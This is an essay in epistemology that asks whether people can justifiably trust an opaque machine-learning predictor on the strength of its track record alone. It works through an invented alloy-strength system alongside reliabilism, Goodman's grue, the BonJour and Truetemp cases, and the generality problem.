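# Process reliabilism and trust in inductive reasoning that humans cannot follow

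## The question: trusting a predictor whose concepts nobody understands

In epistemology, process reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a type of process that tends to produce true beliefs. The standard examples are eyesight, memory and everyday reasoning. Some machine learning systems are a newer and harder case, because they predict better than people do by sorting things under concepts that nobody can state. Can a person be justified in believing such a system's predictions because of its past success, without understanding the concepts?

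An invented example makes the question definite. A firm owns a system that predicts whether a new alloy will crack under load. The system sorts alloys by a property, Q. If it finds Q in an alloy it predicts that the alloy will hold, and if it does not, that the alloy will crack. No engineer can define Q. It is not hardness or grain size, and nobody has managed to write it down as a combination of familiar quantities. The firm has cast and loaded 2,000 alloys and compared what happened with what the system predicted. This list of checked predictions is the system's track record:

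| Metals in the alloy | Predictions checked | Wrong | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| Three | 400 | 13 | 3.25% |
| Four | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2% |

An engineer now asks about an alloy of six metals. The system finds Q in it and predicts that the alloy will hold. Nobody has checked a prediction about a six-metal alloy, and she wants to know whether she may believe this one before anyone builds a part from it.

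### Process reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) wanted to explain justification without using related terms such as "warranted" or "has good grounds". Older proposals had looked at what a person believes, for instance at whether the proposition could possibly be false. Goldman replied with several counterexamples. In one, a man called Nelson believes a very complex mathematical truth, which could not have been false, but he arrives at it through utterly confused reasoning. His belief is unjustified because of how he came to hold it.

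Goldman then asked which causes make a belief justified. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization often produce errors, while perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. He proposed that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it. Because reliability comes in degrees, so does justification. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away, because brief, distant looks mislead more often.

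Goldman defines a process as a type of procedure that turns inputs into outputs. It has to be a type because only a type can be right 80% of the time. Some processes take no beliefs as inputs. Others, such as reasoning, start from beliefs, and we can't expect them to produce truth from false premises. Goldman therefore required these processes to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that their outputs must mostly be true when their inputs are true. He also required the input beliefs to be justified.

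The engineer's case fits this second pattern. She reads on the screen that the system predicts "hold" and infers that the alloy will hold. The reliability of her belief about the screen depends on her eyesight. The system's accuracy affects her inference, which is conditionally reliable only if most alloys for which the system predicts "hold" do hold. Goldman needed an inference like this to account for outside equipment, because he counted, "with some hesitation", only events inside the believer's nervous system as parts of the process. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the process beyond the believer and calls a belief in an algorithm's output justified if the algorithm itself is reliable. On either version, someone still has to decide which process type the inference belongs to, since "trusting this system" and "trusting this system about four-metal alloys" have different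 error rates.

Goldman did not specify how reliable a process must be to justify a belief, but he allowed that processes which sometimes err can still do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the threshold must presumably be well above one half. A success rate of 98% would seem to meet any such threshold.

It is less clear what the rate measures. Goldman spoke of a "tendency" to produce true beliefs, and he noted that the word could mean the actual long-run frequency of true beliefs or a propensity, which also covers cases that could arise but never do. Suppose the system has made only the 2,000 checked predictions, and the firm retires it after the six-metal question. Its lifetime frequency of true predictions will be 1,961 out of 2,001 if the last one is right and 1,960 if it is wrong, which is about 98% either way. The propensity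 depends on how the system would have done on all the alloys nobody asked it about, including those with six metals.

Goldman left open whether reliability is a frequency or a propensity. He thought people have no occasion to separate the two, because they ordinarily assume that the frequency they have observed would roughly hold in the long run and in realistic cases that never come up. The engineer cannot assume this for the six-metal alloy. Durán chooses propensity and adds that reliability is not merely a matter of track record. (He also describes Goldman's own version as the frequency one, which the 1979 paper does not support.) Propensity looks like the better reading for the engineer too, because she wants to know about a kind of alloy that the past frequency does not include. However, she has to infer a propensity, because she cannot count it as she can a frequency.

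### Opacity

This theory does not require the engineer to know what Q is. Goldman rejected the assumption that a justified belief must come with an argument the believer can state. This is why process reliabilism is the natural theory to try on such systems, and why philosophers debating opaque computation have drawn on it.

That debate goes back to *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) and to Humphreys's earlier work. He called a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. What counts as relevant varies with the process. In a mathematical proof, for example, one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

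Humphreys was writing mainly about simulations, in which scientists start from their own model but lose track of what follows from it because the computation is too fast and complex to retrace. The alloy system adds a further obstacle. Even if the developers printed every number it computes on the way to a prediction, and the engineer had years to read them, she would still not know what Q was. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a related problem. Someone who could follow every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape, and Weinberg asks how they would ever recognize turbulence or temperature in it. But physicists already had the concept of temperature and knew what they were looking for, while the engineer has no concept of Q.

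Here, a system is opaque if no human can follow how it gets from input to output or explain those steps in concepts they understand. A metallurgist might define Q next year, and nobody knows whether it will always be beyond human understanding, but the engineer has to decide now whether to trust the system.

### Grue, and a concept without a history

Her ignorance of Q matters partly because not every regularity in past cases gives reason to expect more of the same. The standard demonstration comes from Goodman (1983), *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which grew out of lectures given in 1953. Suppose that all the emeralds examined before some time t are green. Goodman calls a thing "grue" if it is examined before t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. A stone does not have to change colour to be grue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the evidence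 fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first hypothesis predicts that the next emerald examined after t will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue. Goodman remarked that you can find regularities anywhere.

A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect further instances. "Green" is projectible and "grue" is not. Goodman explained the difference by entrenchment, meaning that people have often used "green" in generalizations that had held up so far, while nobody has used "grue" that way. When two hypotheses conflict and fit the same evidence, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. He defined a hypothesis as projectible if it has some positive instances, no negative ones and some undecided cases, and if better entrenched hypotheses override every conflicting rival that meets the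 same conditions. If there is such a rival and neither overrides the other, the hypothesis is non-projectible.

Q does badly on this test. Forty checked alloys have already refuted the strict hypothesis that alloys hold when they have Q and crack when they lack it, so we first have to weaken the hypothesis to "nearly always" and extend Goodman's rule slightly to cover it. We can then define a second property, Q*. An alloy has Q* if someone tests it before the end of this year and it has Q, or if nobody tests it before then and it lacks Q. In the track record, the alloys that have Q* are exactly those that have Q, so the record supports "alloys nearly always hold when they have Q* and crack when they lack it" equally well, with the same forty exceptions. The two hypotheses give opposite predictions for alloys that the firm first tests next year.

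In Goodman's theory, "green" overrides "grue" because people have long used "green" to generalize. Q has no such advantage over Q*, because no engineer has ever generalized with either. The system has in a sense used Q 2,000 times, but Goodman held that inductive validity is rooted in how people have used words to describe and anticipate the world, and Q is not a word in anyone's vocabulary. By his rule, neither hypothesis overrides the other, so Q is non-projectible.

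The engineers cannot dismiss Q* as a contrived version of Q with a date stuck on, because nobody has a definition of Q. *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef 2024) describes how the philosopher Rudolf Carnap drew a similar line between primitive properties such as green and complex ones such as grue. Drawing that line requires knowing what the properties are, and for all the engineers can tell, Q itself contains a hidden switch of the kind that makes grue objectionable.

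Philosophers have also looked for entrenchment outside language. Quine found it in the sense of similarity that evolution has built into human cognition, where Q also seems to be absent. Realists such as Hilary Kornblith and Richard Boyd looked to the world instead, arguing that a good predicate for induction picks out a real kind of thing. Q might meet that standard very well, possibly better than any term in metallurgy, and its success on 1,960 alloys is some evidence that it does. But Hatef points out that people can study their language and cognition to find out what is entrenched there, whereas they have no immediate access to the structure of the world. They would usually rely on science to learn which kinds are real, but Q is not among the kinds science recognizes.

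A committed reliabilist might say that if the engineer's way of inferring is in fact reliable, her belief is justified, and that grue troubles only those who insist on seeing how premises support a conclusion. Hatef considers a version of this view and argues that it mistakes what the riddle is about. Goodman took the rule of induction for granted and asked which predicates people should use with it, and a reliabilist has to choose predicates like everyone else. Roberts (2014) raises a different objection in *Again With the Grue!*, the draft of a talk, locating the mistake in the grue inference somewhere other than in the predicate. If Roberts is right, all predicates are equally suitable for induction, and Q's lack of a history doesn't count against it.

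### From the property to the process

The engineer has a way round the difficulty that does not depend on settling it. She need not generalize about alloys with Q at all. She can generalize about the system:

1. Of 2,000 checked predictions, 1,960 were true.
2. So the process that produced them tends to produce true predictions.
3. The same process has produced the prediction that the six-metal alloy will hold.
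4. So the six-metal alloy will probably hold.

She projects the predicate "this process is reliable", which she understands, and Q appears nowhere in these lines. Someone can check a prediction by loading the alloy and observing the result. "Reliable" is also well entrenched, since people have long used it to generalize about thermometers and witnesses whose inner workings they could not have described. Duede (2022) uses the term "brute inductive considerations" for trusting deep learning models on their past reliability alone, and denies that this can ground a scientist's reliance on the models.

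The last step is what Roberts, following the philosopher D. C. Williams, calls a statistical syllogism: most Fs are G, this is an F, so it is more likely than not to be G. Further information can defeat this inference. If most Swedes are socialists and Petersen is a Swede, he is probably a socialist, but that conclusion no longer holds once we learn that he belongs to the Stockholm Ayn Rand Society. The engineer has such information in her own table, where the error rate rises from 1% to 12% as metals are added. The step from line 1 to line 2 also has a problem, because a record with no six-metal alloys may provide no evidence of how the predictor performs on them.

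Durán, who otherwise supports reliabilism, warns against reading too much into line 1. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort some 1,850 identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals by facial traits. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had evidently found some real difference between the two sets of pictures. Durán still denies that its output justifies anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. The example is a stronger objection to trusting high scores than to reliabilism. Sorting one collection of photographs correctly is much narrower than being right about people in general, and a reliabilist can agree that the network never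 showed the wider kind of reliability. The engineer has to ask which kind her 2,000 alloys are evidence of.

A reliabilist like Goldman can answer that her belief is justified if the process tends to produce true predictions about alloys like hers, even if nobody ever learns what Q is. Scorzato (2024) takes the opposite view, that statistical analysis alone can never establish how reliable a model is, because people must be able to interpret the model before they can assess its reliability.

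## What the person who defers needs: a reliable source, or evidence that it is reliable

Two steps lead to the engineer's belief that an alloy will hold. The system uses an induction from its training data to predict, from the metals in the alloy, that it will hold. The engineer then reads the prediction on her screen and believes it. A reliabilist has to assess her habit of believing what the system predicts, because only the habit ends in a belief.

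A person's habit of relying on a system can be more or less reliable than the system itself. Suppose three engineers had used the system on the same 2,000 alloys before anyone loaded them. The first believes every prediction and is right about 1,960 alloys, or 98%. The second forms no beliefs about alloys of four metals, so she has 1,900 beliefs, of which 28 are false, and is right 98.5% of the time. The third overrules the system on 100 alloys because he dislikes how they look. If his dislike is unrelated to their strength, about 98 of those 100 predictions were right, so he ends up with about 1,864 true beliefs, or 93%.

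For this reason Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object to calling a computer process reliable by itself. They take their examples from KIARA, a project to develop a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. When the robot's screen labels something "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that it is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits stays cautious. The robot also draws a radiation map, which its developers designed for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this could easily misread the map in a contaminated laboratory, even if the robot is working as designed. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that the reliable process has to include the person, so the same machine can give one user justified beliefs and another user unjustified ones.

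The machine's part in forming the belief still matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Sanford Goldberg about testimony, in which a listener believes an informant whose perception falls just short of justifying his own belief. Goldberg holds that the flaw in the informant's perception makes the listener's belief unjustified, even if she judged his trustworthiness faultlessly. If Goldberg is right, the engineer can handle her screen perfectly and still have an unjustified belief because the system is unreliable.

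### Norman and Truetemp

None of this settles what she has to know about the system. Suppose that in her first week at the firm she believes its predictions, although she hasn't seen its track record and nobody has told her where it came from. To set aside untested kinds of alloy, suppose too that she asks only about alloys of two metals, for which the system is wrong 1% of the time. Her beliefs then come from a very reliable source that she has no reason to think reliable.

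Laurence BonJour raised this problem for reliabilism in 1980 with the example of Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power or his having it. One day the power makes him believe that the President is in New York City, without giving him a vision of either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, BonJour found it intuitive that Norman's belief isn't justified, although simple reliabilism seems to imply that it is.

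Keith Lehrer told a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in the head of a man called Truetemp, along with a device that turns its readings into thoughts. Truetemp keeps having accurate thoughts about the temperature, accepts them without reflection and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer held that when Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he doesn't know that it is.

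Externalist theories of justification allow facts beyond the believer's access, such as the reliability of her eyesight, to justify her beliefs. Internalist theories require that she have access to whatever justifies them. Norman and Truetemp are both internalist examples, but BonJour denies that Norman's belief is justified, while Lehrer denies that Truetemp has knowledge. A reliabilist could agree with Lehrer and still call Truetemp's belief justified, if knowledge requires something more, but she can't answer BonJour's example this way.

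Truetemp is the closer match for the new engineer, because he too relies on a device that somebody built. If the surgeon had shown him a week of his own temperature thoughts next to a thermometer's readings, hardly anyone would still object to his believing them. The engineer in her first week has a little more to go on than Truetemp, because she knows that her beliefs come from a screen and may assume that firms don't buy useless software. But an internalist will reply that she is better placed than he is only because these are reasons.

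### Reliabilist replies

Goldman had already proposed in 1979 that a belief from a reliable process is unjustified if the believer had another reliable process available that would have led her to give the belief up. He meant this condition to cover defeaters. Suppose Alice sees a red vase and believes it is red, but a friend tells her it is a white vase under red light. She could have believed her friend and given up her belief, so she is no longer justified in holding it. Goldman later suggested that Norman's belief is defeated too, presumably because Norman could have reflected on how rarely people who feel clairvoyant turn out to be clairvoyant.

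In her first week, the engineer has at least two other processes available. She could reflect that she knows nothing about this software and that much software is bad, and then she would stop believing it. Or she could read the record, and then she would keep believing it. On Goldman's wording, one available process that would make her stop is enough to make her belief unjustified. Once she has read the record, the same reflection would no longer make her stop, so her belief is justified. Both verdicts seem right.

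However, Jack Lyons and Bob Beddor have both pointed out that the condition fails when one defeater defeats another. A colleague might tell the engineer that the system broke down last night, and the maintenance log might then show that he was thinking of a different machine. Believing her colleagues would still be a reliable process available to her, and if she believed this one, she would stop believing the prediction. Under Goldman's condition, her belief would therefore still be defeated, even though the log has removed the only reason to doubt it.

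Other replies fit her case less well. Lyons requires beliefs that are not inferred to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. This excludes the beliefs Truetemp gets from his implant, but it doesn't cover the engineer, who infers hers from a screen. In later work, Goldman suggested that people judge Norman by consulting mental lists of reliable and unreliable processes, and that clairvoyance resembles processes on the unreliable list, such as extrasensory perception. By that account, people will approve of the new engineer if her screen reminds them of a thermometer, but not if it reminds them of a horoscope. This may well be how people judge, but it doesn't help her decide whether to believe the screen.

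Some reliabilists now require evidence as well as reliability. In Juan Comesaña's version, the believer must base her belief on some evidence, and forming that belief on that evidence must be a reliable type of process. Norman fails because he has no evidence. The engineer passes even in her first week, because she has the word "hold" in front of her and believing it is in fact reliable. A version that Goldman proposed in 2011 is stricter, because the believer's total evidence must support the belief and a reliable process must have produced it. A word on an unexplained screen hardly supports a claim about metal, but it does support one when the engineer also has the record.

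A reliabilist can also explain why the record matters without relying on internalism. Suppose the firm runs ten such systems, which its engineers consult equally often. One is right 98% of the time and the other nine are right 60% of the time. The habit of believing whichever system the firm provides leads to true beliefs 63.8% of the time. Believing only systems with an excellent record raises this to 98%, provided that the records are long enough to expose the bad systems and that the firm checked the predictions against real alloys. In her first week, the engineer had a poor habit but happened to be using the good system. This explanation depends on describing her habit broadly, as trust in the firm's systems rather than in this one, and Goldman's theory does not determine which description is correct.

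### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Nico Formanek adapted reliabilism to computers in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), with simulations in mind. They called a belief justified if it results from a reliable computational process, and they listed four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which are checks that a program computes what it should and that its results match the world
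- robustness analysis, which is a check that the results survive changes in the assumptions
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations
- expert knowledge

As Schmidt and Blatt point out, Durán and Formanek's theory, computational reliabilism, also requires people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. Neither Norman nor the engineer in her first week could give any. This requirement makes the theory a hybrid of externalism and internalism.

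In his 2025 chapter, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and sorts what he now calls reliability indicators into three kinds. The alloy firm has one of them:

| Kind of indicator | Examples | What the alloy firm has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical performance | Validation, low error rates, tolerance of a change of domain | 2,000 checked predictions, 98% of them right |
| Scientific practice | Expert knowledge, links to accepted theories and concepts | Nothing that connects Q with metallurgy |
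| Social assessment | Debate, replication, acceptance or rejection by other researchers | Nothing, if no outside laboratory has examined the system |

Durán regards good technical performance as necessary but insufficient. He gives the example of a neural network that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but it reflected differences in the care patients received, and the physicians assumed that the care was the same. They could therefore have drawn a false and dangerous conclusion from a correct prediction.

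His example of social assessment involves BenevolentAI, a system for searching biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against further viruses, especially in patients with poor immunity. The researchers who had proposed the drug largely agreed, so the debate helped establish when people could rely on the system.

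So under computational reliabilism, the engineer's 98% does not justify her belief. Durán calls a system like hers "just a bunch of data analysis", because nothing connects it with the rest of science. He imagines a version of BenevolentAI with the same defect and says that researchers could believe its suggestion of a drug only after relating the drug to what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. But then the trials would justify the belief, and the system would have supplied only the idea. Likewise, if the engineer must cast and load the six-metal alloy before believing that it will hold, she isn't deferring to the system.

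The theory is more permissive about transparency, by which Durán means justifying an output by revealing the inner workings that led to it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue that transparency only moves the problem to a second program. To make an opaque system interpretable, developers often build another program that displays which variables mattered, for instance as a heat map. The user finds the picture appealing and believes it shows what the system did, but she has no reason to believe this unless the second program is transparent too, and it may be as opaque as the first.

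This argument proves less than Durán and Jongsma want. If validation and a good track record can justify trust in an opaque system, they can also justify trust in an opaque program that explains it, and the explanation would then be further evidence. Some explanations don't need such a program. If a metallurgist discovered that Q is a ratio of two measurable quantities, anyone could check this by hand. Durán also holds that justifying an output by the functions that produced it is circular, but that can't be true in general, since the steps that lead to a theorem also justify it. Reliabilists can say that transparency is unnecessary, but they have no good argument that it is useless.

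### Duede's objection

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in trusting deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, but denies that a track record justifies them. He argues that the record of deep learning as a whole doesn't help, because nobody knows how many attempts to train a model failed, and that scientists judge a model by its own accuracy anyway. They measure accuracy on test data that the model hasn't seen but that comes from the same source as its training data. A good score is evidence about further data of that sort. In many fields, however, rare and extreme cases occur far more often than a bell curve would suggest, and a test set may include few of the ones that matter. Training can also produce many models that score equally well but behave differently in use. To pick out the good ones,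 scientists would have to know what the models had learned, which they can't because the models are opaque.

Duede asks whether deep learning resembles other things that people trust without understanding. He begins with instruments that work by a physical process their users need not understand, such as a Geiger counter, in which radiation sets off an electrical charge. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody at the time could properly explain refraction, and alchemists used litmus for centuries without the concept of pH. They could rely on these tools because a lawlike process connected each tool with the world, and because they had learned by experiment when it worked. In Duede's view, a neural network has no such connection, because it is a mathematical function, and pen and paper could in principle replace the computer that runs it.

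Simulations are also mathematics, but scientists know which principles they have programmed into a simulation and when those principles apply. With a neural network, they know every calculation but cannot say what principle those calculations carry out.

That leaves experts. A physicist may believe a theorem without reading the proof, because a respected mathematician proved it and others reviewed the proof. Duede agrees with the philosopher John Hardwig that a chain of appeals to authority must end with someone who has the evidence. Even if a neural network had reasons for its outputs, nobody could examine them, so a chain that led to the network would not end with such a person. Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which he expects to come from experiments on the models.

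Duede criticizes people who rely on test scores alone, and Durán rejects that too. Durán's indicators include tests on data from outside the training distribution, which are meant to reveal limits that an ordinary test set conceals. An externalist might instead answer that Duede asks what justifies the belief that a system is reliable, when the engineer's belief is that an alloy will hold. The externalist could add that children have justified beliefs about what they see without any opinion on the reliability of eyesight. This answer is weaker than Durán's because it would also make Norman's belief justified.

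Duede's comparison with instruments is also weaker than it looks. He writes that mercury "will always expand at the same rate when heated", so the thermometer's behaviour doesn't depend on people. But the trained alloy system is at least as constant, because the same input can give the same output every time. Its outputs may still fail to match real alloys, but a mercury thermometer can also give wrong readings. Mercury freezes at about −39°C, and people had to find out by experiment where the thermometer stopped being useful. If experiments were enough to establish the limits of an instrument nobody understood, Duede needs to explain why they can't be enough for the alloy system.

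There is such a reason, though it isn't the one he gives. A thermometer responds to one quantity, so a few trials at each end of the scale will find its limits. If the firm can choose from thirty metals, it can combine four of them in 27,405 ways and six of them in 593,775 ways, even before it varies the proportions. It has tested 100 alloys of four metals. Unless the firm knows which alloys are alike in the respects that matter to Q, it can't find the system's limits by trials, as people did with the thermometer. So Duede is right that the engineer can't tell from her record where she can rely on the system. The obstacle is the number of possible cases together with the opacity, and an opaque system with fewer inputs might well count as an ordinary instrument.

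### Someone to hold responsible

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a problem that better testing would not solve. Modern science depends on teams in which no one can check everything. A biologist who uses a statistician's results often couldn't check them even in principle, so she has to trust him. Koskinen distinguishes trust from mere reliance, because someone you trust can betray you, for instance by inventing data, while a rope you rely on can only fail. Koskinen agrees with many philosophers of science that collaboration requires this moral kind of trust, backed by peer review and other controls.

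Scientists can fit ordinary instruments into this arrangement. A user who doesn't understand a microscope trusts the people who built it and do understand it, and they can take responsibility for it. Koskinen argues that there are no such people for an opaque AI system. She mentions a small printed patch that researchers designed to make image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. It is not entirely clear why the patch works, so no developer could have taken informed responsibility for the weakness in advance. Koskinen thinks Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists use such systems, but objects that they ignore the difference between trust and reliance and leave out responsibility.

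Koskinen argues that even if human minds are opaque too, scientists don't rely on what went on in a colleague's head when they accept a claim. They expect a public justification that others can examine, and it need not resemble the thinking that led to the claim. She therefore objects to using an opaque system's output itself as the justification, but not to using the system only to suggest hypotheses that people then test by other means.

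The alloy firm could partly satisfy her. Nobody can answer for Q, but the people who cast and loaded the 2,000 alloys can answer for the record, and they could betray the engineer by leaving out failures. The record is also public in the relevant sense, because another laboratory can repeat the tests. For this purpose, Schmidt and Blatt propose independent certifiers, which would assess the system together with its users, as clinical trials assess a drug in patients. Users without technical knowledge could then rely on their certificates. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the main design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. This requires some transparency, but nobody has to define Q. Someone could then be blamed for a careless test, but nobody could be blamed for an error that careful testing could not have found,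 and on Koskinen's view that gap remains.

### Believing a prediction and acting on it

These disputes concern different questions. BonJour and Goldman disagree about whether a belief is justified. Duede also asks about justification, but for the belief that a system is reliable. Koskinen asks what scientists may responsibly build on. Someone could accept her whole argument and still think that the engineer, working alone with a good record, is justified in expecting a two-metal alloy to hold.

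Humphreys has since raised a difficulty that is mainly about knowledge. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) gives the example of a program that identifies suspects by their faces. Suppose it has an excellent record and then places one innocent person at the scene of a crime. The error counts the same as any other and hardly changes the program's success rate, but Humphreys holds that a single egregious mistake can be grounds for no longer treating the program as a source of knowledge.

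Durán replies that such errors occur when one of the reliability indicators is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He cites the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself after a software failure.

 

This is a good diagnosis of the Ariane 5 failure, where engineers could read the code. It is less promising for the alloy system, because nobody could tell from its 40 errors which check was missing.

Schmidt and Blatt hold that a process needs a higher success rate to count as reliable enough when its errors would be more serious. This view, which remains controversial, draws on a well-known pair of examples. You remember that your bank opens on Saturdays, so you drive home on Friday without depositing a cheque. If little depends on the deposit, people tend to say that you know the bank will be open. If a delay would be disastrous, they tend to say that you don't know until you have checked.

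The alternative is to keep the standard for belief fixed and raise the standard for action when the stakes are higher. Suppose a test of a two-metal alloy costs €1,000 and a broken part costs €1 million. If there is a 1% chance that "hold" is wrong, skipping the test has an expected cost of €10,000. The engineer should pay for the test, though she can still justifiably believe that the alloy will pass. This account seems clearer, because her evidence about the alloy is the same whatever the part costs. Durán and Jongsma similarly say that a physician needs a justified belief in a medical system's result to act on it, but that this belief is not sufficient.

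Either way, she needs to know how likely the prediction is to be wrong. The firm's table lists four error rates, from 1% to 12%, and she has to decide which applies to her belief.

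## Choosing which process the record belongs to

An engineer believes the system's prediction about a four-metal alloy. The system's predictions are right 98% of the time overall, but 88% of the time for four-metal alloys. If a process had to be right 90% of the time to justify a belief, her belief would be justified when we describe her process as trusting the system, but not when we describe it as trusting the system about four-metal alloys.

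The problem of choosing which type of process to assess is called the generality problem. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Conee and Feldman regard it as fatal to the theory. Their example is Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near the house. Only a type of process has a success rate, and the process in her eyes and brain belongs to many types, including forming a belief by sight, telling a tree's species from the shape of its leaves, and telling the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last type usually produces false beliefs, but it includes Smith's case because a window pane is a solid obstruction.

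The engineer's belief that the six-metal alloy will hold also belongs to many types. The table includes the ten systems imagined earlier, only one of which is very accurate.

| What the engineer is doing | Success rate so far |
| --- | --- |
| Believing whichever of the firm's ten systems she is given | 63.8% |
| Believing this system | 98% |
| Believing this system about an alloy of more than two metals | 95% |
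| Believing this system about an alloy of more than three metals | 88% |
| Believing this system about an alloy of six metals | None |

The rates for alloys of two metals (99%) and three metals (96.75%) are missing because her alloy belongs to neither group. Even the 98% depends on which alloys the firm happened to test, three quarters of which had two metals. If the firm had tested equal numbers of two-, three- and four-metal alloys, and the error rate for each kind had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 94.6%.

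Someone who already thinks the belief is justified can usually find a type of process with a high success rate, and someone who doubts it can find one with a low rate. Conee and Feldman therefore demand a general rule for choosing the type. They argue that saying only that "the relevant type" must be reliable is like saying that the suitable type of horse wins races. The types must also have success rates that fit how justified the beliefs seem, and the rule must not covertly rely on another theory of justification. A rule with just two types, belief on adequate evidence and belief on inadequate evidence, would give plausible results, but only because the evidence would determine which beliefs counted as justified.

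Everyday categories don't meet these conditions. For example, a quick glance is enough to see that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. Narrower categories help only up to a point, since a category that contains a single belief has a reliability of either 100% or 0%. Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution "worse than bleak", though several philosophers have since proposed one.

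### Rules for choosing the type

Juan Comesaña's version of reliabilism defines the relevant type of process as believing a particular proposition on particular evidence. An engineer who looks only at the word "hold" has the same evidence for every alloy the system approves, so her success rate is about 98%, if "hold" is as accurate as "crack". A colleague who also considers that the alloy has four metals bases his belief on different evidence, and his success rate is 88%. On this rule, she is better justified than he is because she ignored something relevant. Comesaña could treat the firm's table as a defeater once she has read it, but that would not solve the problem for an engineer who never reads it. The rule would also seem to make Nelson's process perfectly reliable, even though he reached a mathematical truth by confused reasoning, because nobody who believes that truth can be wrong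 about it, whatever their evidence.

James Beebe's rule looks better suited to the firm's table. Dutant and Olsson (2013) explain in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that Beebe starts with beliefs that thinkers with the same basic capacities form by using the same procedure on the same kind of problem. He then divides them by every factor that changes the probability of a true belief, and stops when no such factor is left. The day of the week presumably isn't such a factor, but the number of metals is, so beliefs about four-metal alloys get their own type.

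Dutant and Olsson proved that the division must continue until each type contains only true beliefs or only false ones. Dividing a mixed type into its true and false beliefs changes the probability of truth more than any other division. The four-metal predictions would divide into 88 true ones, with a success rate of 100%, and 12 false ones, with a rate of 0%. Every true belief would then be justified, including a lucky guess, and every false one would be unjustified. Ignoring small differences doesn't help, because in any mixed type the success rate of either the true beliefs or the false ones differs from the overall rate by at least 50 percentage points.

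Dutant and Olsson argue against the obvious repair, which is to forbid groups that people can define only by mentioning whether the beliefs are true. In their counterexample, Smith calls every tree with biggish leaves a maple. This is a bad method, but it does much better near maple trees, and people can define the group of beliefs he forms there without mentioning truth. Likewise, a program that printed "hold" for every alloy would do very well at a foundry that made only strong ones. Samuel Kampa proposed another repair in *A new statistical solution to the generality problem* (2018), but philosophers dispute whether it works.

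Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, suspects that the generality problem is less serious in practice than in theory, because people tend to describe what someone is doing in the same way. Psychologists have found that people who see a kitchen chair usually call it a chair, not a piece of furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" is a broad term, but it still lets them infer that the object has a seat and that they can sit on it. Olsson expects similar agreement about beliefs, so that if Wilma is looking at a tree in daylight, most people will think of her as seeing a tree and will agree that this is reliable.

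He also proposed a test in which one group would watch some twenty film scenes and decide whether each character's belief was justified, while another group decided whether the character had formed it reliably. If the answers matched, reliabilism would fit the ordinary concept of justification even without an explicit rule. Martin Jönsson later described three related experiments in *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013). In two of them, people chose their own words for ways of forming beliefs, and the results support a middle level like that of "chair".

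Most people would probably say that the engineer relied on the computer's output. That description also covers weather forecasts, horoscope apps and the firm's nine bad systems, and nobody has measured their combined success rate. Lyons adds in *Algorithm and Parameters* that research into how people describe a process explains why they judge a belief to be justified, which may have little to do with whether the belief is justified.

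Lyons's own rule takes process types from cognitive psychology. Two beliefs come from the same process if the person reached both by the same steps and the psychological variables that systematically affect those steps, such as attention or mood, had the same values. A difference in subject matter isn't enough to make two processes distinct. Psychologists don't think people recognize dogs by one process and cats by another, and Lyons suggests this is because no injury could remove one ability without the other.

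By this rule, the engineer uses one process for every alloy, provided that she reads the screen with the same care each time. The number of metals affects whether the system is right, but not how she reads the word "hold". Lyons accepts the same consequence for a birdwatcher who identifies all birds by a single procedure and is, without knowing it, much better with some species than with others. If the procedure is good overall, her beliefs are highly justified even about the birds she always gets wrong. He compares her with someone who adds two numbers to find their product. This person gets 2 × 2 right, but nobody would call that belief justified. Lyons thinks reliabilists should not separate the good cases from the bad ones in either example.

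Lyons is concerned with justification before defeaters are considered, so he could say that the firm's table undermines the belief about four metals for anyone who has read it. An engineer who had never seen the table would still be as justified about four metals as about two.

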